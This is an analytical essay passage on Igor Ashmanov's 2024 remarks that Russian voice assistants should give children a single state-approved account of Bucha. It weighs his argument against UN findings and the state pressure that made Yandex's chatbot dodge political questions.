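Ashmanov's May 2024 remarks about Yandex's voice assistant best show whether he opposes digital control itself or only control by the wrong people. Fadeyev had asked why Russian assistants would not say what happened in Bucha, the Ukrainian town where Russian troops killed civilians in 2022. He had expected propaganda from the American chatbot ChatGPT but found that it gave both sides, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions* (2024). Novaya Gazeta Europe reported that he called the matter "a fundamental ideological question".

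Ashmanov saw no sense in telling a child that one source blames the Russians for Bucha while another calls it an American and Ukrainian fake. The Moscow Times quoted him as saying about history that even with teenagers "you can't give them many points of view".

This fits his 2013 view that a government should offer its citizens an ideology, so he objects mostly to this one being imported. He wants Russians to control how people are informed, but he seems to oppose surveillance no matter who conducts it. In Perm he objected to cameras that commercial companies had installed, though pupils would need personal space just as much if the police had installed them. He criticised government bodies too.

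Ashmanov's best defence would be that somebody always chooses what a child hears, whether it is parents, teachers or the engineers who train a chatbot, even one trained to give two sides. A seven-year-old cannot weigh rival accounts of a massacre. If an adult has to decide, a Russian parent might prefer a Russian institution to a San Francisco company that has no obligation to her. It is also consistent to want children to be taught but not surveilled.

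The defence works reasonably well for a seven-year-old but badly for a teenager, who will soon have to judge such things alone. Bucha is also a poor example. A single answer approved by the Russian state would probably be false, because United Nations investigators have documented unlawful killings of civilians there by Russian forces. Kraynov feared a ban for a wrong answer, and the state's threats had made the company too frightened to give the answers that officials were demanding. That month Dmitry Medvedev, the former president, had called the same chatbot a "terrible coward" for dodging other political questions.

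Ashmanov's solution requires trust in whoever approves the answer. He has that trust. According to Promote Ukraine, he campaigned for Putin's re-election as one of Putin's official representatives. Parents who don't share his trust could switch the assistant off under the right he proposed in 2020, but their children would still have to study from the single state history textbook that Russian schools introduced for older pupils in 2023.
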